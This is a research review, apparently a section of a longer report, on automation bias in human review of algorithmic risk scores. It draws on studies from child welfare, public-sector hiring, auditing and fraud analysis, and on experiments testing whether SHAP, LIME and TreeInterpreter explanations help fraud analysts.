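A reviewer who agrees with a score may be right. Suppose an insurer gives two reviewers the same 100 claims, each with a recommendation to pursue or clear it, and 80 of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations followed | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 5 | 17 |
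| All recommendations followed | 85 | 85 |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 71 |

Both reviewers followed 85 recommendations and overrode 15. The first overrode only wrong recommendations. The second did no better than chance at choosing which ones to override, and made more mistakes than the insurer would have made by following every recommendation.

A test for automation bias must check whether people follow wrong scores despite contrary evidence. An adjuster who pursues a high-scoring claim when the file contains nothing else has used the available information reasonably. The test must also compare adjusters who see a score with those who see no score or a colleague's opinion, because an adjuster who ignores photographs that explain the red flag might have overlooked them without a score, or trusted a colleague just as much.

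Fraud units can rarely run this test on their own records because they do not know which scores were wrong. Researchers can set up an experiment in which a score conflicts with other evidence, or study a fault in a real system.

### A score against a written evaluation

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members and chose which of three teachers on trial contracts should lose her job. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

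The written evaluations gave participants a reason to doubt the scores. The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a negative one. Participants who dismissed her were therefore following the score despite the other evidence.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
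| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group dismissed the teacher who had the negative evaluation. Citizens treated the algorithm's score much like the consultants'. Their combined results are compatible with deference to the algorithm being between about 2 percentage points lower and about 4 points higher than to the consultants, so a large effect is unlikely.

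However, the experiments made the warning very easy to notice. Automation bias includes failing to look for other evidence, but these participants did not need to look for it because the evaluation was next to the score. A claims handler may instead have to find one receipt among dozens of documents.

The experiments also do not show whether the participants who overrode the score were right to do so. If the scores really had been 95 per cent accurate, dismissing the teacher with the lowest score might often have been the better choice.

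Alon-Barkat and Busuioc caution that officials could defer more as they gain experience with a system that is usually right. Much of the earlier evidence for automation bias came from aviation and healthcare, where people had long relied on dependable machines, whereas the Dutch participants made a single decision with an unfamiliar system.

### Stereotypes and the childcare benefits scandal

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. About half the participants saw a common Moroccan-Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when she had this name and 8.6 per cent when she had a typical Dutch one.

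Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence to both human and algorithmic advice, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that any effect must be in the expected direction. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. These participants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 12.9 per cent of cases and the Dutch teacher in 6.2 per cent. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The sample was too small to establish whether these two gaps really differed.

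Another weakness of the design is that the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name always had the lowest score. Participants may have been harsher on her regardless of the score. To separate this from selective adherence, the researchers would have needed a version in which she scored well.

The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. It ran in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. Civil servants of Dutch descent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch one, by 5.0 to 8.3 per cent. The civil servants as a whole also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

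A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller and could have been due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal probably made officials more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. This is plausible, but a government-owned research programme ran the survey, so some participants may have given the answers they thought were expected. The results are also weak evidence of how officials would have behaved in 2016, when the childcare benefit model was in use and few people had heard of it.

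### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a system that had accidentally displayed wrong scores. In August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The model estimated how likely the county was to remove a child from home and how likely someone was to report the family again. Staff decided whether to investigate. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the system labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

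A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the model calculated some scores from incorrect information. The researchers recalculated the scores, and most were the same as or close to those staff had seen. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score, which could itself be wrong about the child.

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

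Scores that were too high were harder to catch. Staff investigated calls with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones, except near the top of the scale. They were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong, but still investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled calls, compared with 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory.

Staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, although doing so required a supervisor's approval. The effect of the approval rule alone is hard to measure because the county introduced it together with the score and the label. Among calls that met the criteria for the label, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the system to 71 per cent after it. Yet staff investigated these calls at about the same rate when the fault had lowered the displayed score by more than 12 points, which removed the label and the need for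 approval. The approval rule may therefore have had little effect on serious calls, although that makes the rise to 71 per cent harder to explain.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well. They had heard the call, which was not an input to the model, and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers did not know whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well.

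The recalculated scores may also have made staff look somewhat better at spotting wrong scores than they were. Records can change as a case develops, for example when officials identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to changes that raised the recalculated score, the original score would appear to have been too low, and the staff who chose to investigate would appear to have noticed the error. The researchers thought such changes mattered less than the technical fault.

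### How caseworkers explain a score away

The hotline records contain decisions but not the reasons for them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. Teams chosen at random could see a risk score from 1 to 20, but only after they had discussed the case and formed a view.

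Caseworkers accepted very high or low scores that matched their own decisions, and the researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. Caseworkers found mid-range scores useless. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the predicted chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, but caseworkers discussed only the score. A score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 per cent, and even a score of 20 meant only 35 per cent.

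When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the score. They argued that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or to a single factor such as a parent's drinking, or that it did not account for the family's situation. Some of these objections were sound, because the model did not use the current report and so could give a low score to a recently injured child whose family had no history with the agency. Others were guesses about how the model worked. For example, some caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, but this model did not use them.

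Forming a view before seeing the score protects caseworkers from deferring to it, but also gives them a decision to defend. If they look for faults only in scores that contradict that decision, they will find reasons to dismiss accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both towards more scrutiny of the family. They found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the sample was small, and their estimate is compatible with odds of investigation from about 60 per cent lower to 80 per cent higher for a score 10 points higher. The meetings also took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

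A score can improve decisions even when staff do not follow it closely. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams with access to the score consulted it in at least 73 per cent of their decisions. They investigated about the same share of families as teams without it, and did not focus more on children with high scores. Yet injury-related hospital admissions were 29 per cent lower among the children whose cases they handled.

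The teams' notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised the family's history, which may have left staff more time to consider the new allegation. Staff could also tell which high-scoring children were at low risk of harm. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, the opposite of what selective adherence would predict. These workers had helped to design the tool and knew which information it left out, whereas many workers in Douglas County did not know what went into their score.

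### What carries over to fraud

The child protection studies show that experienced staff can use a score without deferring to it. The hotline's most encouraging result was that staff noticed when a score was too low, which they could do because they took every call. This has little relevance to most fraud units, because insurers usually pay low-scoring claims without a reviewer seeing them. A fraud reviewer's main task is to notice when a score is too high, which hotline staff did less well. Grimon and Mills's finding about high-scoring children is more encouraging on this point.

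Hotline staff also had information that the model lacked, because each case began with a new allegation. A fraud reviewer may see only the facts that produced the score. Reviewers can get new evidence by calling the claimant or inspecting the car, but only if they have time. Twelve minutes was enough for a team to discuss a written report, but not for one adjuster to check a repair bill with a garage.

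The consequences of mistakes also differ. If child protection staff fail to investigate a report of abuse, a child may die, so they have a strong reason to investigate when in doubt. A missed fraud mainly costs money. When a reviewer wrongly pursues an honest claimant, most of the harm falls on the claimant, and targets may encourage the reviewer to do it, as they did at the Dutch tax authority. Findings about caution among child protection workers therefore do not carry over directly to claims staff.

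Child protection staff also get better feedback than fraud reviewers. An investigator visits the family and records what they find, and if staff wrongly close a case, someone may report the family again. A fraud reviewer who clears a claim seldom learns whether that was right, which makes it difficult to learn which scores to distrust.

Researchers disagree about how the type of decision affects automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of the bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while people tend to distrust algorithms that forecast human behaviour. Fraud review is closer to diagnosis, since the claimant either lied or did not. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that forecasting can increase automation bias because it is harder.

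That survey also found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The participants in all four were experts doing a task that suited their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and a reason to finish quickly. A lack of incentive to check may explain much of the bias, according to the survey. Fraud reviewers have more at stake than online workers, but an adjuster with a daily quota also has a reason to finish quickly.

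### Experiments with auditors

Auditors' work is closer to fraud review, since they check a company's accounts and are supposed to follow up signs of fraud. In an experiment reported in AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, some auditors developed a data-based test of a company's figures and others inherited one. The available data contained a red flag. Of those who had developed the test, 54 per cent said that more work was needed and raised the matter with their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26 per cent of those who had inherited it.

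This resembles an omission error, because auditors who inherited a test were less likely to act on a warning. Both groups in the experiment used the same kind of technology, so the result points more to a lack of involvement in building the test than to a general trust in machines. Fraud reviewers nearly always inherit their scores too, from data scientists or an outside supplier.

Two other experiments found that auditors could be too sceptical of advice from specialists who rely on AI (Gies College of Business, 2026). The specialist always reached the same conclusion and only the reliance on AI varied, according to the researchers (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors who had first thought about their weakest skills gave good advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI. This effect disappeared among auditors who had thought about their strongest skills.

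These experiments show that a reviewer's confidence can affect how much weight they give a score, whatever its quality. A manager who makes reviewers more comfortable with AI may therefore increase their reliance on bad scores as well as good ones. The experiments did not measure automation bias, because the advice was never wrong.

### What an override rate measures

Organisations often cite overrides as evidence that staff think for themselves. According to an Associated Press report republished by the Pulitzer Center, staff at the Allegheny hotline disagreed with the scores in about one-third of cases. They were therefore not following the scores automatically, but people can override a score for many reasons. In Senegal, for example, expertise and reluctance could both explain why inspectors neglected the score-selected audits that Bachas and colleagues studied.

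Some overrides make decisions worse. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges also frequently made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. An agency that counted these overrides as proof of independent judgement would be mistaking some harmful decisions for effective oversight.

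Comparing reviewers' override rates for wrong and right scores is more informative. The reviewer in the first section's worked example overrode 50 per cent of wrong scores and 10 per cent of right ones.

Hotline staff overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of the wrong ones. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, staff overrode about 31 per cent of the correct ones. That 12-point gap would show that they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, though far from reliably.

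A fraud unit can estimate these two rates with the planted test cases and random checks described in the first section. A few planted files a year would not provide enough wrong scores for a useful comparison.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Of the 41 human oversight policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for meaningful human input. He argues that such policies have two flaws. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green thinks finding those mistakes is harder than making the original prediction, and doubts that training can fully solve the problem.

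The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable and shifts blame to junior staff. In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although police leaders had chosen to use an unreliable system.

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed the use of a risk score in criminal sentencing, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green finds this contradictory, arguing that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decision. This argument is slightly too strong for fraud referrals, where a score can usefully set the order in which reviewers open files without affecting what they conclude.

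The evidence from child protection also counts against the broadest version of Green's first claim. Hotline staff corrected many scores that were too low, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial made better decisions with a score than without one. Green briefly mentions the hotline study as an exception, and the trial results came out after his article. But the hotline staff had information the model lacked, experience of working without the model, and authority to disagree with it. Green's description fits reviewers without these advantages better.

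His second claim holds up better because, even if reviewers are capable, it requires only that an organisation relies on them without showing how well they perform, as DWP does. Green adds that even ideal oversight cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. The simulations of US tax audits support a related point, since perfect reviewers would have left much of the racial disparity in place.

Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve the system. If reviewers had to override the algorithm often, the agency would have to improve it or stop using it.

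He recommends testing human oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do the work. The second stage is essential for fraud scores, because members of the public may check less carefully than staff or lack the knowledge to recognise a suspicious repair bill.

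## Do explanations help fraud analysts? Two experiments with the same task

Green would require agencies to prove that their staff can oversee an algorithm before the agencies use it. Explaining each score to staff is a common proposal for helping them do this. Two experiments tested it with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed payments to the same online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that the analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, changed the design and found that the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but that explaining it had no measurable benefit. Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, had staff on both research teams, so neither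 team had an obvious interest in showing that explanations fail.

### The payments that reach an analyst

The retailer's random forest model gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82 per cent) and declines those that score over 617 (about 3 per cent). Payments in the review band between these scores go to an analyst, as do some others that match the retailer's own rules. About 15 per cent of the payments in the experiment's review band were fraudulent.

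In earlier sections, reviewers at insurers and tax authorities receive the highest-scoring cases. Here the system declines the highest-scoring payments without prior review, and analysts receive the cases that the model could not settle. The analysts see the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

In both experiments, each explanation listed the six inputs, out of 111, that had most influenced the score, with those that had raised it in red and those that had lowered it in green. The researchers produced the lists with SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, the three feature attribution methods introduced in the first section. Such lists are still in use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move criminals' money through their bank accounts. For each flagged account,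 the system picks the top ten of 280 SHAP values.

### How SHAP computes the list

Suppose the average payment scores 300, and one payment scores 540 because the buyer opened the account today, the delivery address differs from the billing address, and the order is large.

SHAP uses the model's average score when only some of these facts are known, which it estimates by filling in the unknown inputs with values from other payments. Suppose the average is 340 when only the new account is known, 360 for the address alone and 330 for the order size alone. For pairs, it is 480 for account and address, 370 for account and size, and 390 for address and size.

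The method then reveals the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each one adds.

| Order in which the facts appear | New account | Different address | Large order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account, address, size | 40 | 140 | 60 |
| Account, size, address | 40 | 170 | 30 |
| Address, account, size | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Address, size, account | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| Size, account, address | 40 | 170 | 30 |
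| Size, address, account | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 90 | 110 | 40 |

The averages are the SHAP values. They add up to 240, the difference between this payment's score and the average one. In general,

contribution of input i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and v is the average score when the model knows only those inputs. With 111 inputs there are 2¹¹¹ possible sets, far too many to calculate one by one. Both experiments used TreeSHAP, a version that exploits the structure of decision trees to avoid this.

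TreeInterpreter in effect uses one order per tree, the order in which the tree tests the features. A tree that tested the address, then the account, then the size would give the values in the third row, and the new account would top the list instead of the address. LIME instead makes thousands of altered copies of the payment (5,000 in the first experiment), scores them all, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

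Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53 per cent, or about three, of the six inputs each listed for a payment. LIME shared 41 per cent with SHAP and 23.5 per cent with TreeInterpreter. An analyst with LIME's list and a colleague with TreeInterpreter's would therefore have seen mostly different reasons for the same score. LIME also drew on only 34 of the 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in about 90 per cent of its lists, so it did little to distinguish one payment from another.

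### What the list leaves out

In the invented payment, the new account alone adds 40 points and the address alone adds 60, but together they add 180. The combination looks suspicious because a thief with a stolen card number has to open an account and send the goods somewhere other than the cardholder's home. An analyst who sees 110 for the address and 90 for the account cannot tell that each matters mainly because of the other. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) raises a related objection for money laundering. There, a large transfer is suspicious because of its place in a chain of transfers, which a list of separate inputs cannot show.

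The list also explains why this payment scored higher than the average payment, but the analyst needs to know what separates it from the honest payments in the same queue. Every payment in the band scored well above average, and about 85 per cent of them are honest. A different reference group would give different contributions, and the screen does not show which group the method used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, traces many of their failures to unstated choices like this one. Another such choice is how to fill in unknown inputs. Using values from other payments can produce impossible buyers, such as someone who opened an account today and has already placed 40 orders, and the model's score for such a buyer means little. The taxonomy also warns against treating a contribution as a cause. Even if the address added 110 points to the score, the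 buyer may just be sending a present.

### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues chose payments so that half were fraudulent, and analysts had to approve or decline each one. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with the data alone, then 200 with the score as well, then 300 with each type of explanation.

The analysts made the right decision 62.0 per cent of the time with the data alone. Adding the score cut this to 51.0 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin, though they decided a quarter faster. Adding explanations as well raised accuracy to 56.5 per cent with TreeInterpreter, 58.6 with LIME and 59.7 with SHAP.

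The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers tested at the 10 per cent level, which accepts a result that chance would produce up to one time in ten. The harm from the score was significant at that level (p = 0.08) but would not have been at the more usual 5 per cent level. None of the three explanation groups differed significantly from the group with the score alone. Together they averaged about 58 per cent, and chance would produce a gap that large between them and the score-only group roughly one time in 16. Explanations may have helped, but the experiment did not establish that they did.

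### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15 per cent and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

The main measure was now money. The researchers assumed that an honest buyer is worth four times the value of the payment, counting later purchases. Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value on average, because the buyer may use another card or may leave for good. Approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. The share of possible revenue lost is then

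(0.8 × honest payments declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all honest payments)

with payments measured in dollars. An escalated payment counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

The choice of measure matters because accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all payments had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13 per cent of possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition.

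| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 |
| Also random reasons | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 |
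| Also irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 |

Analysts were faster and significantly more accurate with the score. They caught the same share of frauds and wrongly declined fewer honest buyers (12 per cent instead of 19). The improvement hardly changed the revenue lost, because wrongly declining a buyer costs less than missing a fraud.

Explanations had no detectable benefit, in money or in accuracy. They slowed the analysts down, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Analysts caught a share of frauds about ten percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help people find fraud. For any single method, the data are also consistent with a gain or loss of about five percentage points in accuracy, so a small benefit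 remains possible. Senegal's risk flags had no detectable effect on audit results either.

### Fake reasons and real confidence

The last two rows of the table are placebos. For the random lists, the researchers picked model inputs regardless of their influence. For the irrelevant lists, they used details such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4. If analysts had done better with genuine lists than with the placebos, the content of the explanations would have been useful. If they had done equally well with both, having any list at all might have made them look more carefully.

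Fake explanations are a useful control because they can improve decisions too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and found that highlighting random words improved their decisions, as genuine highlighting did. The fraud analysts, however, performed about the same whether they saw a list of genuine reasons, a list of fake ones or no list.

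Yet the analysts could tell genuine explanations from fake ones. They said they were sure of their decision in 12 per cent of cases with the data alone and 24 per cent with the score. With genuine explanations, this rose to between 27 per cent (SHAP) and 36 per cent (LIME). With fake explanations, it was about the same as with the score alone, and analysts rated the information as much worse. But they did not escalate more of the payments shown with fake explanations. LIME produced the highest confidence and also the largest loss of revenue, although the difference in revenue was not significant.

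An organisation that chose an explanation by asking its staff would therefore have learned little about whether it worked. Many evaluations still rely on users' opinions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit professionals rated SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions 4.3 out of 5, which measures how much they liked the explanations rather than whether the explanations helped them.

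*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found similar results. It collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, on medical, credit, income and payment data. It compared giving people no explanation with giving them one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown inputs. Each person saw a randomised mixture, so practice could not favour one version. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by 49 to 58 per cent. The version participants found clearest ignores all relationships between inputs, so clarity was not a guide to realism either.

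Fake explanations can do harm. In *Don't Be Fooled*, an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations next to correct advice made performance worse, and participants picked up faulty ways of doing the task. The fraud analysts may have avoided this because they saw the placebo explanations last, after hundreds of payments with explanations. One analyst said that when an explanation made no sense, they stopped using explanations and worked faster.

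### Fewer second looks

The analysts escalated 5.9 per cent of payments before they could see the score and 2.2 per cent once they could, or about 30 in 500 compared with 11. This may be the most important result for anyone who relies on human review. A senior analyst can research the buyer or call the customer, so an escalation brings in evidence that neither the model nor the first analyst had.

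The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment, because each escalation adds ten minutes to the total time. The analysts' own decisions became only about six seconds faster.

Fewer escalations would be welcome if the score had correctly resolved the analysts' doubts, and the revenue figures show no sign of harm. But the payments were in the queue because their scores were inconclusive, so the scores were a poor reason to feel surer about them. If the model had a systematic fault, escalating less would have given the analysts fewer chances to discover it.

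The analysts may also have escalated less often because practice made them more comfortable with the task. They saw the data-only payments first, and their escalation rate was lowest in the placebo conditions at the end. Other evidence suggests that seeing the machine's answer has an effect of its own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy restored only part of that willingness.

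An organisation that introduces a score could compare its escalation rates before and after. It could also ask senior analysts to review a random sample of the cases that nobody escalated, to see whether any should have been escalated.

### Why the experiments disagree about the score

The score appeared to harm accuracy in 2021 and to improve it in 2022. A likely reason is the difference in fraud rate, because analysts who catch the same share of frauds and approve the same share of honest payments have a very different accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. In the first experiment, analysts who saw only the data caught 35.9 per cent of frauds and correctly approved 84.3 per cent of honest payments. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, this gives an accuracy of 0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3 = 77.0 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for each condition.

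| What analysts saw | 2021, half fraudulent | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2022, 15% fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After the adjustment, four of the five rows are within three points of each other. The first experiment's main finding, that analysts did best with the data alone, also disappears, because all three explanation groups now do slightly better. The row for the score alone still has a ten-point gap.

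Part of that gap may exist because the artificial sample changed what a score meant. If 15 per cent of payments with a score of 540 are normally fraudulent, about half of the payments with that score in the 2021 sample were fraudulent. An analyst who knew from experience what 540 normally meant would have approved too many frauds. This fits the fall in frauds caught, from 36 to 25 per cent, when analysts saw the score, but it does not explain why they also declined more honest payments.

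Chance probably also played a part, since that row is based on about 200 decisions. On a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time when they saw only the data, but 63 per cent when they also saw the score. If the score had been misleading all of them, it should have pushed them towards the same answers. The 2022 result is the better guide because it comes from more payments and a realistic fraud rate.

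Neither experiment provides much evidence about analysts in general. The same three people, the only ones available, took part in both, so they began the second with experience of the first. In both experiments, all three saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so improvement with practice could look like a benefit of the score. They also got no feedback on their decisions, whereas at work they regularly hear about their mistakes and might learn which explanations to trust.

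### Three uses of an explanation

People who call for explanations may want them for different reasons. An explanation can help the analyst decide the case, for example by pointing to the delivery address. It can also help the analyst notice that the score is wrong, perhaps because the "new" account belongs to a customer of ten years who changed email address. Finally, it can help the person with the score contest it. For example, a buyer who is told that the address was the problem can explain that the order is a present.

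The two experiments tested the first use. They provide little evidence about the second, because the analysts saw only inconclusive scores and neither paper separately reports how they did when the model was wrong. The retailer's model makes its confident mistakes outside the band, where the system acts before any analyst looks. Neither experiment tested the third use, since no buyer received an explanation.

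### Spotting a wrong score

Researchers call the second use appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of it as people's ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference. The paper distinguishes this from simply obeying a good system, which can also make people more accurate.

Explanations can improve people's decisions overall without helping them reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three points. People followed right advice more often (74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 without explanations) but were no better at rejecting wrong advice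 (37.7 per cent compared with 40.0, a difference that could be chance). They had become more willing to agree, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right.

Most fraud referrals are wrong. In the first section's worked example, only 20 per cent of referred claims are fraudulent. If explanations made the people reviewing these claims more willing to agree with a referral by the same amounts, their accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, and the extra mistakes would keep honest claimants under suspicion.

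Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate verdicts behind the advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although agreement was no sign that the advice was right, and they took no notice when the verdicts disagreed. Across all the cars, participants who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice 35.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent for those who did not. Displaying the components of a composite fraud score could similarly make analysts less likely to reject a wrong score, since the components may agree only because of double counting.

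Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), found that explanations had opposing effects on 200 people who estimated prices with advice from a system. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was associated with following wrong advice less often. But people also trusted the system more and felt that it bore more of the responsibility, both of which were associated with following wrong advice more often. In a fraud unit, either effect could be stronger, depending on how staff understand their own role.

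Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles and found that, on average, explanations improved people's performance only slightly compared with the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential inputs, similar cases or changes that would alter the result.

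Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), such suggestions led people into wrong decisions about tutoring, with or without explanations. When they saw only a wrong AI answer, online workers got the question wrong 75.5 per cent of the time and experienced tutors 66 per cent.

Some explanations have helped, though. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations linking a chatbot's claims about data to the steps and results behind them. With citations, people tended to believe correct claims more, and incorrect claims less, than with no explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looking for defective products and radiologists looking for lung lesions did better with a score and a heatmap than with the score alone. *Feature-Guided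 Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that a method of choosing similar examples helped non-experts judge whether a model had classified something correctly.

In the first two cases, people could check the explanation for themselves. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung, and a reader can follow a citation to the result. A fraud analyst who reads that the address added 110 points can confirm that the addresses differ, but this does not show whether the buyer is a thief. The analysts in the second experiment asked for reasons they could easily verify against the rest of the file, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. The police analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods on their own initiative.

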